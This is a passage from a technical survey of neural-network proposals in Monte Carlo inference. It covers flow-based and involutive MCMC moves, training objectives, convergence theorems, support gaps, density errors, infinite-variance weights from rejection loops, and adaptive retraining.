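The most telling test uses a target with two peaks of equal weight in 50 dimensions. Around $\beta = 0.2$, the farther peak holds only about 0.012 percent of the probability, so a population of 1,000 particles would have 0.12 there on average, and one of 80,000 would have about ten. With equal computation, initial SMC runs with 1,000 particles kept the far peak in 3 percent of 100 attempts, and runs with 80,000 kept it in 85 percent. Nguyen and colleagues then trained SSS from one run of each size. The 80,000-particle run had given the far peak a share of 0.23, which training corrected to 0.49. The 1,000-particle run had lost the peak, and training never recovered it, even though the long-run guarantee still applied because the Gaussian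 noise in every step gives the proposal a positive density everywhere.

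## Neural proposals inside Markov chain Monte Carlo

Nguyen and colleagues ran a Markov chain between their network's proposals, but the chain was standard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A network can also be part of the chain, where it can propose a complete new state, propose a change to the current one, or reshape the space so that an ordinary sampler moves through it more easily. Each design needs its own acceptance ratio, and if the ratio is wrong, the chain samples from the wrong distribution however long it runs.

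### Proposing whole states

Physicists who simulate fields on a grid usually change only a few sites at a time, because the chain would reject most larger changes. Successive states are then almost identical, and near a phase transition the chain may need a very long time to produce an independent one. In *Training normalizing flows with computationally intensive target probability distributions*, Białas, Korcyl and Stebel (2023) describe an alternative in which a neural network proposes an entire configuration independently of the current one. The network is a normalizing flow for continuous fields or an autoregressive network for discrete systems. The sampler accepts the proposal with the probability given earlier for independent proposals, $\min(1, w(x')/w(x))$, so only rejections make successive states correlated.

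This design scales badly with the number of variables. Suppose the variables are independent and the network's error on each one adds 0.01 to the reverse KL divergence. The errors add up in $\log w$, which is then roughly Gaussian, so the long-run acceptance rate is approximately $2\Phi(-\sqrt{D})$, where $D$ is the total divergence and $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The chain accepts about 75 percent of proposals with 10 variables, 32 percent with 100, and one in 600 with 1,000.

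In *Semi-Empirical Objective Functions for MCMC Proposal Optimization*, Cannella and Tarokh (2021) trained a flow to sample the 785 coefficients of a model that tells two handwritten digits apart. Their test chains rejected every proposal from the flow, so they never moved, even though each had the correct long-run distribution. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Bayesian Computation*, Winter, Campbell and colleagues (2023) expect low acceptance in high dimensions for almost any setting of a flow's parameters, and recommend proposals that depend on the current state.

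### Why the reverse move and the Jacobian matter

The simplest such proposal is a network $f$ that maps the current state $x$ to a candidate $f(x)$. This does not work on its own, because detailed balance requires equal probability flow in both directions between any two states. If the sampler never proposes the move from $f(x)$ back to $x$, it must reject every move. A common solution is to make the network invertible and propose $f(x)$ or $f^{-1}(x)$ with equal probability.

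The acceptance ratio must also account for how the network stretches space. Suppose $f(x) = 2x$, the target is uniform between 1 and 4, and a coin flip decides whether to apply $f$ (heads) or its inverse (tails). The lower part of the target, from 1 to 2, has probability 1/3, and the upper part, from 2 to 4, has probability 2/3. From the lower part, heads moves the chain to the upper part, while tails proposes a point outside the target, so the chain stays put. From the upper part, tails moves the chain to the lower part, and the chain stays put on heads.

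Since $\gamma$ is constant between 1 and 4, a sampler that compares only $\gamma(x')$ with $\gamma(x)$ accepts every move that stays in this interval. It moves from either part to the other with probability 1/2 per step, so it spends half its time in each part instead of the correct one third and two thirds.

The error arises because doubling spreads the states of a short interval over one twice as long. A small interval of width $dx$ around $x$ has probability proportional to $\gamma(x)\,dx$, and its image has probability proportional to $\gamma(2x)\cdot 2\,dx$. The correct rule is therefore

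$$\alpha(x \to x') = \min\left(1, \frac{\gamma(x')}{\gamma(x)}\left|\frac{dx'}{dx}\right|\right).$$

The last factor, the Jacobian, is 2 for upward moves and 1/2 for downward ones. The chain still accepts every upward move but now accepts only half of the downward ones, so it spends twice as long in the upper part.

With these moves alone, a chain that starts at 1.3 visits only 1.3 and 2.6. It also needs moves that change the state within each part, but those moves would not correct the wrong shares.

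Most samplers get this variety from random noise. Xu and Campbell (2025), in *Asymptotically exact variational flows via involutive MCMC kernels*, give the general rule. The sampler draws noise $v$ from a density $\rho(v \mid x)$ and applies to the pair $(x, v)$ a map $g$ that is its own inverse, known as an *involution*. It accepts the result $(x', v')$ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\gamma(x')\,\rho(v' \mid x')}{\gamma(x)\,\rho(v \mid x)}\left|\det\frac{\partial g(x,v)}{\partial(x,v)}\right|\right).$$

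Applying $g$ again returns $(x, v)$, so the reverse move always exists. The coin toss is a special case in which $v$ includes the side of the coin and $g$ turns the coin over after each move.

### Networks that propose moves

*A-NICE-MC*, which Song, Zhao and Ermon introduced in 2017, simplifies the ratio by using a network that preserves volume. Such a network can be built from layers that shift some variables by an amount depending on the others, which changes the shape of a region but not its size. The Jacobian is then 1, and when the noise does not depend on the state, the rule becomes

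$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\gamma(x')\,\rho(v')}{\gamma(x)\,\rho(v)}\right).$$

A-NICE-MC tosses a coin to choose between proposing a move with its network and proposing one with the network's inverse. Its training doesn't account for the inverse moves, although the sampler proposes them half the time. Winter and colleagues also point out that current volume-preserving networks perform worse than those without that restriction.

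Spanbauer, Freer and Mansinghka (2020), in *Deep Involutive Generative Models for Neural MCMC*, removed the coin toss by designing networks that are involutions by construction. Their basic block splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$ and uses any invertible network $h$:

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; \big(h^{-1}(b),\; h(a)\big).$$

Applying the block twice returns $(a, b)$. In a single block, each half of the output depends on only one half of the input, so they combine several blocks in symmetric arrangements that mix the halves and remain involutions. With volume-preserving blocks, the acceptance rule is the same as for A-NICE-MC. They also prove that these networks, given enough capacity, can approximate any continuous random move on a bounded region as closely as desired, though the proof does not show that training will find such a network.

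Their only experiment samples a mixture of six Gaussians in the plane. The chain accepted nearly all the involutive network's proposals, compared with about half of A-NICE-MC's initial ones. It moved freely among all six peaks within 10 steps, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had not done so after 10,000. However, the training algorithm uses true samples from the target, which show where the peaks are, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not have this information.

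*L2HMC*, published by Levy, Hoffman and Sohl-Dickstein in 2018, starts from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and adds networks to its steps. The standard method treats the state as the position of a particle rolling over the landscape $U(x) = -\log\gamma(x)$, gives it a random momentum $v$, and follows its path in small steps. Each step changes the momentum by $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(x)$, moves the position by $\varepsilon v$, and changes the momentum again. In the simplified account by Winter and colleagues, L2HMC replaces the momentum update with

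$$v \;\leftarrow\; e^{S(x)} \odot v \;-\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{Q(x)} \odot \nabla U(x) \;+\; T(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and the learned functions $S$, $Q$ and $T$ rescale the momentum, rescale the gradient and add a push. The position update has the same form, with three more learned functions that depend on the momentum. If all six output zero, the method is ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

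A particle with ordinary random momentum rarely has enough speed to cross a region of low probability, but the learned rescaling can speed it up. Rescaling changes volume, but the Jacobian is easy to compute because each update multiplies its variables by $e^{S}$. The acceptance ratio therefore gains a factor of $e$ raised to the sum of all the $S$ outputs along the path. The sampler chooses its direction at random, so it can also propose the reverse path.

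Thin, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2020), in *MetFlow*, allow any normalizing flow $T$ as the move. They attach a direction $d$, either $+1$ or $-1$, to the state and propose $(T^{d}(x), -d)$. If both directions are equally likely, the acceptance probability is

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\gamma(T^{d}(x))}{\gamma(x)}\left|\det\frac{\partial T^{d}(x)}{\partial x}\right|\right),$$

which is the rule from the doubling example in many dimensions. They prove that this step satisfies detailed balance for every flow.

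MetFlow applies several such steps in a row, each with its own flow or its own noise, to draws from a simple starting distribution. At each step, the state moves forwards, moves backwards or stays put. Five steps can therefore send a draw to as many as $3^5 = 243$ places. This helps when the target has separate peaks, because a single continuous map has trouble splitting one cloud of points into several. On eight Gaussians in the plane, MetFlow found every peak with five steps, while the same kind of flow without the Metropolis correction found them all only from some starting points. Samples after five steps are still approximate, but adding 145 more steps with fresh noise made them more accurate without further training.

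### Reshaping the space

A flow can also make the target easier for an ordinary sampler. Let $x = T(z)$, and run the sampler on $z$ instead of $x$. The unnormalised target for $z$ is

$$\tilde\gamma(z) = \gamma(T(z))\left|\det\frac{\partial T(z)}{\partial z}\right| ,$$

and for a symmetric proposal, such as a random step of fixed average size, the acceptance probability is $\min(1, \tilde\gamma(z')/\tilde\gamma(z))$. The sampler then converts each $z$ back to $x$. If the flow had learned the target perfectly, $\tilde\gamma$ would be a standard Gaussian.

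For example, suppose the target is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 1,000 in the other. Steps small enough for the narrow direction take a very long time to cover the wide one. Under the map $T(z_1, z_2) = (z_1, 1000\,z_2)$, the target is round in the $z$ coordinates, so a step of size 1 in $z$ suits both directions. Flows extend this idea to targets that bend or change width from place to place. For these targets, the Jacobian varies and no longer cancels in the acceptance ratio.

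An imperfect flow does less damage here than with independent proposals, because the sampler can still take small steps through the distortions the flow leaves. Cabezas, Sharrock and Nemeth (2024), in *Markovian Flow Matching*, chose a random walk in $z$ over independent draws because it performed better in their experiments. They say its advantage is greatest in high dimensions, where small random steps can make up for an overfitted flow. But if the flow leaves two peaks far apart in $z$, local steps still have to cross the gap between them.

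### Reusing proposals across models

All these networks learn a single target, so a new model means training again. In *Meta-Learning MCMC Proposals*, Wang, Wu, Moore and Russell (2018) instead train proposals for small patterns that recur in many graphical models. The sampler updates a block of variables $x_B$ while holding the rest, $x_R$, fixed, and accepts with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\gamma(x_B', x_R)\;q(x_B \mid x_R)}{\gamma(x_B, x_R)\;q(x_B' \mid x_R)}\right).$$

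Block Gibbs sampling draws the block from its exact conditional distribution, which makes the acceptance probability 1, but this usually takes too much computation for large blocks. Redrawing variables together can help even when there are only two. If two binary variables are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and agree 99 percent of the time, a sampler that updates one at a time breaks the agreement only about once in 100 updates, so it rarely gets from both being 0 to both being 1. Redrawing the two together makes that switch about half the time.

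In a graphical model, a block's conditional distribution depends only on nearby variables and the parameters that link them to the block. Wang and colleagues train a network that takes both as inputs, using many examples of the same pattern of connections with different parameters. The trained network can then propose values wherever that pattern occurs, including in models that were not used in training, and the Metropolis step corrects for its errors. They envisage a library of such proposals. On Gaussian mixtures with an unknown number of components, their proposals outperformed a hand-tuned sampler. When labelling names in text, they reached higher final accuracy than Gibbs sampling one variable at a time. That accuracy was measured against human labels, so it is only indirect evidence that the sampler represents the model's posterior better.

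### What the training objectives reward

Since the correction works for any network, training only has to make the chain efficient. Researchers measure efficiency in several ways, and a chain can score well on some of them while missing half the target distribution.

Thin and colleagues use reverse KL. This objective rewards samples that are probable under the target and spread out, but it can favour a proposal that misses a region, as the three-state example showed. Computing its gradient usually means differentiating $\gamma$ with respect to the sample, which is slow when $\gamma$ contains the determinant of a large matrix. Białas and colleagues (2023) avoid this by increasing the density of samples whose $\log w$ is above the batch average and reducing it for the others. Their method was up to ten times faster on a simplified model of electrons and light in two dimensions. The objective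 is still reverse KL, so the faster method is no more sensitive to missed regions.

KL divergence is also a suitable objective only for proposals meant to approximate the whole target. A local proposal that takes short, well-chosen steps has a high divergence from the target even when it is efficient, and Cannella and Tarokh note that pure KL objectives cannot tune such proposals properly.

The *expected squared jump distance*, $\mathbb{E}\big[\|x' - x\|^2\,\alpha(x \to x')\big]$, works for both local and global moves. It rewards long moves that the chain accepts. A chain can score well by jumping back and forth between two distant peaks, so L2HMC adds a term that penalises states from which the expected jump is small. Cannella and Tarokh compared the two objectives by training the same flexible proposal with each on four equal Gaussians arranged in a cross, with opposite centres 8 apart.

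| Training objective | Acceptance rate | Mean squared jump | ESS per proposal, position | ESS per proposal, squared position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump distance | 0.975 | 66 | 1.10 | 0.0006 |
| L2HMC objective | 0.974 | 66 | 1.12 | 0.0006 |
| Cannella and Tarokh's objective | 0.67 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Independent draws from the target | 1.00 | 34 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The ESS here is computed from correlations along the chain rather than from importance weights. Each chain trained for jump distance jumps between two opposite Gaussians and never visits the other two, yet it scores better than perfect sampling on mean squared jump and on ESS for position. The squared distance is 64 between opposite centres but only 32 between neighbouring ones, so visiting a neighbour lowers the mean squared jump. L2HMC's penalty does not help because every state still has a long jump available. The average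 position along each axis is correct by symmetry, and the error shows up only in the squared positions.

Cannella and Tarokh's own objective minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi\big) - A\,n\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log\alpha(x \to x')\big]\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of variables. Its unique optimum is independent sampling from the target. They set $A$ to about 0.18 so that the objective reproduces the known best step size for a simple random walk. For this experiment, they trained with samples drawn directly from the target, so the jump-distance objectives failed even though the training data covered all four peaks.

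A-NICE-MC and the involutive networks use adversarial training, which replaces the formula with a second network, the *discriminator*. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the chain's output from reference samples, and the proposal is trained to make them harder to distinguish. Spanbauer and colleagues apply the discriminator after a fixed number of chain steps, which favours chains that approach the target quickly. A discriminator that compares pairs of samples can also penalise correlation between successive states. If no reference samples exist, earlier output of the chain can replace them.

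One can also train a flow on the chain's history by minimizing the forward KL divergence, as Sasli and colleagues do for wave packets. This rewards the flow for covering every region the chain has visited, but no others, as with Gu and colleagues' particles. Training during the run also makes each move depend on the chain's earlier states, so detailed balance alone no longer proves convergence.

### Alternating local and global moves

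A chain can alternate between different kinds of moves in a fixed order, and it will preserve the target if each move does. In one method that Winter and colleagues review, the sampler makes about ten local steps for each independent proposal from a flow. The local steps follow the gradient of $\log\gamma$ with added noise. They explore the current peak and supply samples for training the flow, which learns to propose jumps between peaks. However, each peak needs at least one chain that starts there, because the local steps are unlikely to find new peaks.

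Markovian flow matching, the method of Cabezas and colleagues, tries to find the peaks by *tempering*, the gradual change from a broad distribution to the target that Nguyen and colleagues also use. Many chains run in parallel. After a set number of local steps, each chain takes a random step in the space reshaped by the flow. The flow is continuous: instead of a stack of layers, a network gives every point a velocity $u_\theta(x, t)$ that carries it from a Gaussian to the target between times 0 and 1. Training draws a Gaussian point $x_0$, the current state $x_1$ of one of the chains and a random time $t$, and minimises (up to a small smoothing constant)

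$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|u_\theta\big((1-t)x_0 + t x_1,\; t\big) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The network learns the average velocity of straight paths from the Gaussian to the chains' states. Training does not require solving the flow's equation of motion, but making each flow move does. A numerical solver introduces small errors into both the move and its density, and the Metropolis step does not remove them.

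On a mixture of 16 Gaussians, taking a flow step after every 10 local steps reduced the distance from the target to about 0.003, compared with 0.019 for training on local moves alone. These figures are for samples drawn directly from the trained flow, not from the corrected chain. On two larger problems, with 64 and 1,600 variables, flow steps were much rarer and made almost no difference. Tempered SMC without a network had lower average errors on both problems. It took 4 and 6 seconds, compared with 54 and 143.

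Xu and Campbell work in the opposite direction and build a flow out of Markov chain steps. An ordinary accept-or-reject step is not invertible, because a rejected move and an accepted one can end at the same state. They therefore rewrite each step as an invertible map $f_t$, controlled by random numbers, that leaves the target exactly unchanged. In one version, the sampler fixes the random numbers for $T$ maps, picks $K$ at random from 1 to $T$, draws a starting point from a simple density $q_0$, and applies $f_K$ first and $f_1$ last. The density $q_T$ of the result satisfies

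$$\frac{q_T(x)}{\pi(x)} = \frac{r(y_1) + r(y_2) + \cdots + r(y_T)}{T}, \qquad r(y) = \frac{q_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the point that the sampler reaches from $x$ by undoing $f_1$ first and $f_t$ last. The unknown constant in $\pi$ cancels. The points $y_t$ behave like a chain that samples the target, and the average of $r$ over the target is 1. As $T$ grows, the right-hand side therefore approaches 1 and $q_T$ approaches $\pi$. This requires no training, whereas a trained flow has a comparable guarantee only at its best possible parameters, which training rarely finds. $q_T$ also provides samples together with their density, so it can serve as a proposal for importance sampling. However, the first of the $T$ components always has weight $1/T$, which limits how quickly the approximation can improve.

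## What the convergence proofs guarantee, and under what conditions

All the samplers described so far rely on limit theorems about what happens as the number of draws, particles or steps grows without bound. The theorems are older than neural proposals and hold for any proposal that meets their conditions. They therefore apply to an opaque network unless training produces a proposal that violates one of those conditions.

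### The limit theorems

For importance sampling, the law of large numbers makes the self-normalised estimate $\hat\mu_N$ converge with probability 1 to $\mu$, the average of $f$ under the target, provided that $\mu$ is finite and $q$ is positive wherever $\pi$ is. If $w^2$ and $w^2f^2$ also have finite averages under $q$, the central limit theorem describes the error:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\hat\mu_N - \mu) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{w(x)}{Z}\right)^2 \big(f(x)-\mu\big)^2\right].$$

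This second theorem provides the error bars. In the three-state example, $\sigma$ is 0.63 for the share of state 1, so 10,000 draws give a typical error of about 0.006.

For SMC, the same conclusions hold as the number of particles grows with the number of stages fixed, if the conditions hold at every stage. The intermediate targets also matter, because if a learned twist function assigns zero to a partial answer that the final target allows, resampling deletes that partial answer and no later stage can bring it back.

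For Metropolis–Hastings, detailed balance ensures that a chain already distributed according to the target stays that way, but it does not guarantee convergence from other starting points. The chain must also be able to reach every region that has positive probability under the target. With independent proposals, this holds if $q$ is positive wherever $\pi$ is. If $\pi(x)/q(x)$ also never exceeds some constant $M$, then after $n$ steps the probability of any event differs from its target value by at most $(1 - 1/M)^n$. In the three-state example, $M$ is 3. *Adaptation of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Sampler with Normalizing Flow Proposals* (Brofos, Gabrié and colleagues, 2021) starts from this bound.

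### Regions that the network cannot propose

The proposal described earlier draws states 1 and 2 in the ratio two to one and never draws state 3. Importance sampling with this proposal converges to shares of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Every weight equals 9, so the ESS is at its maximum.

A network that outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian formally meets the requirement that the proposal cover the whole target, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. Forty standard deviations from the centre, the density is around $e^{-800}$, which satisfies the theorem even though in practice a sampler will never draw such a point. Other output layers can violate the requirement. If the network sets the limits of a uniform or truncated distribution, those limits may exclude part of the target. For discrete choices, the usual softmax layer gives every option a positive probability in exact arithmetic,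 but half-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so smaller probabilities can become exactly zero. Software that keeps only the most probable options deliberately sets the others to zero.

A defensive mixture repairs this whatever the network does. Suppose the sampler draws complete answers from the prior with probability $\beta$ and from the network otherwise. Then $q(x) \ge \beta\,p(x)$, and therefore

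$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{q(x)} \le \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\beta}.$$

If the likelihood has a maximum, the weights are bounded. The mixture then guarantees support, finite variance and the bound $M$, though $M$ may be very large.

### Errors in the reported density

The proofs assume that the $q(x)$ in the weight is the density from which the sampler really draws. Suppose the code reports $\hat q(x)$ instead. The weighted average of $f$ then approaches

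$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\gamma(x)}{\hat q(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \int \gamma(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{\hat q(x)}\,f(x)\,dx ,$$

so the sampler converges to a distribution proportional to $\pi q/\hat q$. An independent Metropolis chain has the same wrong limit. A constant error factor cancels, but an error that varies from place to place does not. If the code in the three-state example reports 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the estimated share of state 1 converges to 0.54 instead of 0.60. The ESS fraction rises from 0.47 to 0.54, so the faulty sampler looks slightly better than the correct one.

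Normalizing flows can make such errors in several ways. Winter and colleagues point out that some designs can be inverted only approximately, and that *planar* flows, whose layers have the form $z + a\,h(w^{\top}z + b)$, are invertible only for some parameter values. For example, the one-dimensional planar flow $x = z - 2\tanh z$ is not invertible, because every $x$ between about $-0.53$ and $0.53$ comes from three different values of $z$. The true density there is a sum of three terms, but the change-of-variables formula, applied to the $z$ that the sampler drew, gives only one of them. Importance sampling then converges to a distribution that counts this region three times. Constrained training can prevent this.

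When a map's inverse is only approximate, applying the map and then the inverse does not return exactly to the starting point, so a Markov chain that uses both directions satisfies detailed balance only approximately.

Continuous flows introduce another error, which comes from the numerical solver. As a point moves with velocity $u$, its log density changes at the rate $-\nabla\!\cdot u$. A computer replaces the motion with finite steps such as $x \to x + h\,u(x)$. The exact change in log density for this step is $-\log|\det(I + h\nabla u)|$. Most solvers add $-h\,\nabla\!\cdot u$ instead, which is wrong by an amount of order $h^2$. Using the exact determinant for each step removes this error, provided that every step is invertible, but large determinants take a long time to compute.

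Many implementations estimate $\nabla\!\cdot u$ from random vectors instead of computing it exactly. The resulting estimate of $\log q$ is correct on average, but the weight contains $1/q$. Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ in $\log q$ multiplies the average weight by $e^{s^2/2}$, so the limit is wrong if $s^2$ varies with $x$. Users can at least check for solver error by halving the step size and seeing whether the densities change.

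### Finite variance

Infinite variance does not change the limit, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean, and the mean weight is always $Z$. But the central limit theorem does not apply, so the usual error bars are not valid, and the estimate can look stable for a long time before one very large weight shifts it.

A proposal network with a Gaussian output layer can easily produce importance weights with infinite variance. For a Gaussian target with standard deviation 1 and a Gaussian proposal with the same mean and standard deviation $s$, the weights have finite variance only if $s^2 > 1/2$. A network that underestimates the standard deviation by 30 percent, giving $s = 0.7$, does not meet this condition.

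Inference compilation has a less obvious version of the problem. Programmers write *rejection loops*, which redraw a value until it meets some condition. For example, a program might obtain a positive Gaussian value by drawing from an ordinary Gaussian until the result is above zero. In *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, Naderiparizi, Ścibior and colleagues (2019) report that, in their experience, these programs usually contain such loops. Standard inference compilation proposes a value on every pass through the loop and multiplies together the weights of all the draws, including the rejected ones.

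Write $p$ for the program's distribution on one pass and $q$ for the network's. Define

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right)^{2} \Pr(\text{reject} \mid z)\right].$$

This is the probability of a rejection under $q$ times the mean squared weight of a rejected draw. Each further rejection multiplies the contribution to the second moment by $S$, so the rejected draws together contribute

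$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{\text{rejected}} w_k^2\Big] = q(\text{accept})\,\big(1 + S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots\big),$$

which is infinite when $S \ge 1$. The same calculation for the mean gives $q(\text{accept})/p(\text{accept})$, which is finite.

Suppose that the program rejects half its draws, while the network has learned to reject only 10 percent. Every rejected draw then has weight $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and $S = 0.1 \times 25 = 2.5$. The variance is infinite here because the proposal rejects too rarely, whereas Naderiparizi and colleagues attribute infinite variance to proposals that reject too often. Since $S$ is never smaller than $p(\text{reject})^2/q(\text{reject})$, any network whose rejection rate is below the square of the program's rate gives infinite variance.

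The example also shows how slowly an average can converge when the variance is infinite. Runs with no rejections contribute half of the mean weight, runs with one rejection a quarter, runs with two an eighth, and so on, but each additional rejection makes a run ten times rarer. A sample of 10,000 runs will typically include no run with more than four rejections, and so miss about 3 percent of the mean weight. Taking ten times as many runs only halves the missing part.

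Naderiparizi and colleagues prove that the mean is finite and correct, which is enough for the law of large numbers. This contradicts their claim that with infinite variance the self-normalised estimate "can converge to an arbitrary point". Their experiments nevertheless show how bad the estimates can be at practical sample sizes. In the first experiment, a program infers the mean of a Gaussian from one observation, using a deliberately poor proposal. The formula above gives $S \approx 0.94$, just below the threshold, and the naive estimate converged, with a low ESS. The second experiment uses a mixture of two Gaussians. There $S$ is about 9 for the same proposal, and the naive estimate never settled on the right answer.

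They also tried a proposal that exactly matches the posterior of the accepted values, and the naive weights failed again. The loop draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, while that posterior has a standard deviation below 1. Therefore $p^2/q$ grows without limit in the tails, where the loop rejects almost everything, and $S$ is infinite.

Their remedy starts from the distribution of the accepted value alone. By Bayes' rule,

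$$\frac{p(z \mid \text{accept})}{q(z \mid \text{accept})} = \frac{p(z)}{q(z)} \cdot \frac{q(\text{accept})}{p(\text{accept})} .$$

The sampler leaves out the weights of the rejected draws and estimates the last ratio separately. It draws fresh values from $q$ and records the fraction that the loop would accept, which estimates $q(\text{accept})$. It also reruns the original loop several times and averages the number of attempts, which estimates $1/p(\text{accept})$. Because the two estimates are independent of each other and of $z$, their product is correct on average. Naderiparizi and colleagues prove that the new weights have finite variance whenever the exact ratio would give finite variance, and in both experiments their estimates approached the correct answer faster. *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (2022) derives the same method as a special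 case of a general scheme, in which the extra loops are auxiliary variables that help infer the rejected draws.

The method requires programmers to mark where each loop starts and ends, and it does not allow observations inside a loop. Its correctness for arbitrary programs with nested loops is a conjecture. At the time, PyProb, a widely used implementation of inference compilation, ignored the rejected draws but also left out the ratio. That avoids the explosion but changes the limit if the ratio differs between runs of the program. In the first experiment, the ratio is about 0.32 on one branch of the program and 1 on the other, so PyProb would have given the first branch roughly three times its proper weight. More training or sampling would not have corrected this, because the error was in the weighting code.

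### Retraining during the run

The Metropolis–Hastings theorem assumes a fixed rule for moving from one state to the next. A chain that keeps retraining its network has no fixed rule, and it can converge to the wrong distribution even if every step is correct by itself.

Suppose the target gives two states a probability of 1/2 each. A good proposal picks each state with probability 0.5, and the sampler accepts every move, so the chain changes state with probability 0.5. A bad proposal picks state 1 with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.1. The Metropolis rule then accepts every move to state 2 but only one in nine moves to state 1, so the chain changes state with probability 0.1 in both directions. With either proposal, used throughout, the chain spends half its time in each state in the long run.

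Now suppose retraining produces the good proposal whenever the chain is in state 1 and the bad one whenever it is in state 2. The chain leaves state 1 with probability 0.5 per step and state 2 with probability 0.1, so in the long run it spends five sixths of its time in state 2. The acceptance ratio is wrong even though the sampler uses the exact density of the current proposal at every step, because the reverse move would use a different proposal.

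In 2007, Roberts and Rosenthal gave two conditions that together rule out such failures:

- *Diminishing adaptation*: the difference between the transition rules at successive steps tends to zero (in probability), even from the worst starting state.
- *Containment*: if training stopped at step $n$, the number of further steps needed to come within any given distance of the target must not grow without limit as $n$ increases (again in probability).

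The two-state chain violates diminishing adaptation because its proposal keeps switching. If the sampler updated its proposal with a probability that shrank to zero, the shares would converge to 1/2. Diminishing adaptation alone is not enough, though. If retraining makes the chance of changing state fall as $1/n^2$, the changes in the rule vanish, but after finitely many moves the chain stays in one state forever.

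Brofos and colleagues work out what the conditions require of a normalizing flow. Diminishing adaptation holds if the flow's parameters converge and its density depends on them continuously. Decreasing the learning rate to zero encourages the parameters to converge. Containment holds if, for any probability below 1, there is a constant $M$ such that $\pi/q$ stays below $M$ throughout training with at least that probability. $M$ can be large, but $q$ must not become arbitrarily small relative to $\pi$ anywhere. They acknowledge that minimising a KL divergence does not guarantee such a bound. On bounded spaces, a defensive mixture of the flow with a fixed distribution guarantees it.

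Adaptation is safer when the sequence of networks does not depend on the chain's past states, because every step then preserves the target and errors cannot accumulate as they do in the two-state example. Training on reverse KL can meet this condition by using separate draws from the network, but training on forward KL usually does not, because it takes its samples from the chain.

Brofos and colleagues tested their approach on a field at 100 grid points with two equally probable shapes. They started 20 chains in one shape and 80 in the other, and combined local moves with a flow trained at a decreasing learning rate. These chains recovered the equal shares, while chains with only local moves stayed in the shape where they started. Because chains started in both shapes, the test doesn't show that the flow can discover a missing one.

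In *Local-Global MCMC kernels*, Samsonov, Lagutin and colleagues (2022) weaken the requirement on the weights. Their sampler, Ex²MCMC, draws several candidates from the proposal, adds the current state, and picks one of them with probability proportional to its weight. It then takes a local step, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They prove that the chain's distribution converges geometrically to the target even if the weights have no overall upper bound. The weights must have finite variance and be bounded on each set where a certain function, which typically grows towards the tails, is below a given level. The local step must also tend to pull the chain back from the tails.

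Suppose the target is a standard Gaussian and the local step handles its tails well. A Gaussian proposal with standard deviation 0.75 then meets the conditions on the weights, even though the weights grow without limit in the tails. A proposal with standard deviation 0.7 does not, because its weights have infinite variance.

Samsonov and colleagues also analyse a version that trains a flow during the run. They prove that the flow's parameters converge to a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero, but the theorem does not cover the samples. It also assumes bounds on the weights that hold for every parameter setting training might reach, which are hard to verify for a real network. Winter and colleagues describe the theory of adaptive flows as partial. It covers independent proposals trained on KL divergence, but not networks trained for jump distance or against a discriminator.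 The simplest way to avoid the problem is to stop training, discard the earlier samples and run the chain with the network fixed.

Sasli and colleagues claim too much when they say their flow can be "retrained aggressively without biasing the result". The Metropolis correction preserves the target for every fixed flow, but it also does so for both proposals in the two-state example. Their defensive mixture helps with containment. For diminishing adaptation, they say that the updates shrink naturally as the training history grows, but they also say that each update trains on the samples collected since the last one. That window stays at 100 iterations, so nothing in their description forces the updates to shrink.

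Any resulting bias is probably small, since each update pools thousands of wave packets from many parallel chains and depends little on any single state. On one small benchmark, runs with and without the flow gave matching posteriors. But this evidence is empirical, and the cited proof does not cover aggressive retraining. Decreasing the learning rate over time, or freezing the flow before drawing the final samples, would restore the convergence guarantee.

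### The target and its code

All these theorems take $\gamma$ as given. If the code that evaluates the prior or the likelihood contains an error, the sampler converges to the distribution that the faulty code defines, and a better proposal only makes it converge faster. The same applies to errors in a network that computes $\gamma$.

In *Deep Probabilistic Surrogate Networks for Universal Simulator Approximation*, Munk, Baydin and colleagues (2019) build such a target. They use a commercial simulator of how composite aircraft parts heat up as they cure to infer the temperature inside a part from measurements at its surface. Because the simulator is slow, they train a second network to imitate it, including its internal random choices, and use this surrogate in its place during inference compilation. This made inference about ten times faster. For three test observations, the surrogate's posteriors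 were close to the original simulator's, with slightly higher temperatures in one case.

The surrogate now defines the target, so the importance weights cannot correct its errors. It also has a support gap, because Munk and colleagues allow it to move from one random choice to another only if that transition occurred in the training runs. Any explanation of the data that needs a different transition has probability zero under the new target, and drawing more samples will not recover it. Putting the original simulator back into the weights would restore the guarantee but give up the gain in speed.

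## What theory says about a finite number of samples

Some theorems bound the error after a given number of draws, steps or particles, whereas a limit theorem does not show how many samples are needed for an accurate answer. The bounds depend on how badly the proposal fits the target, so they show how much a bad network can increase the error.

### A region with one chance in a million

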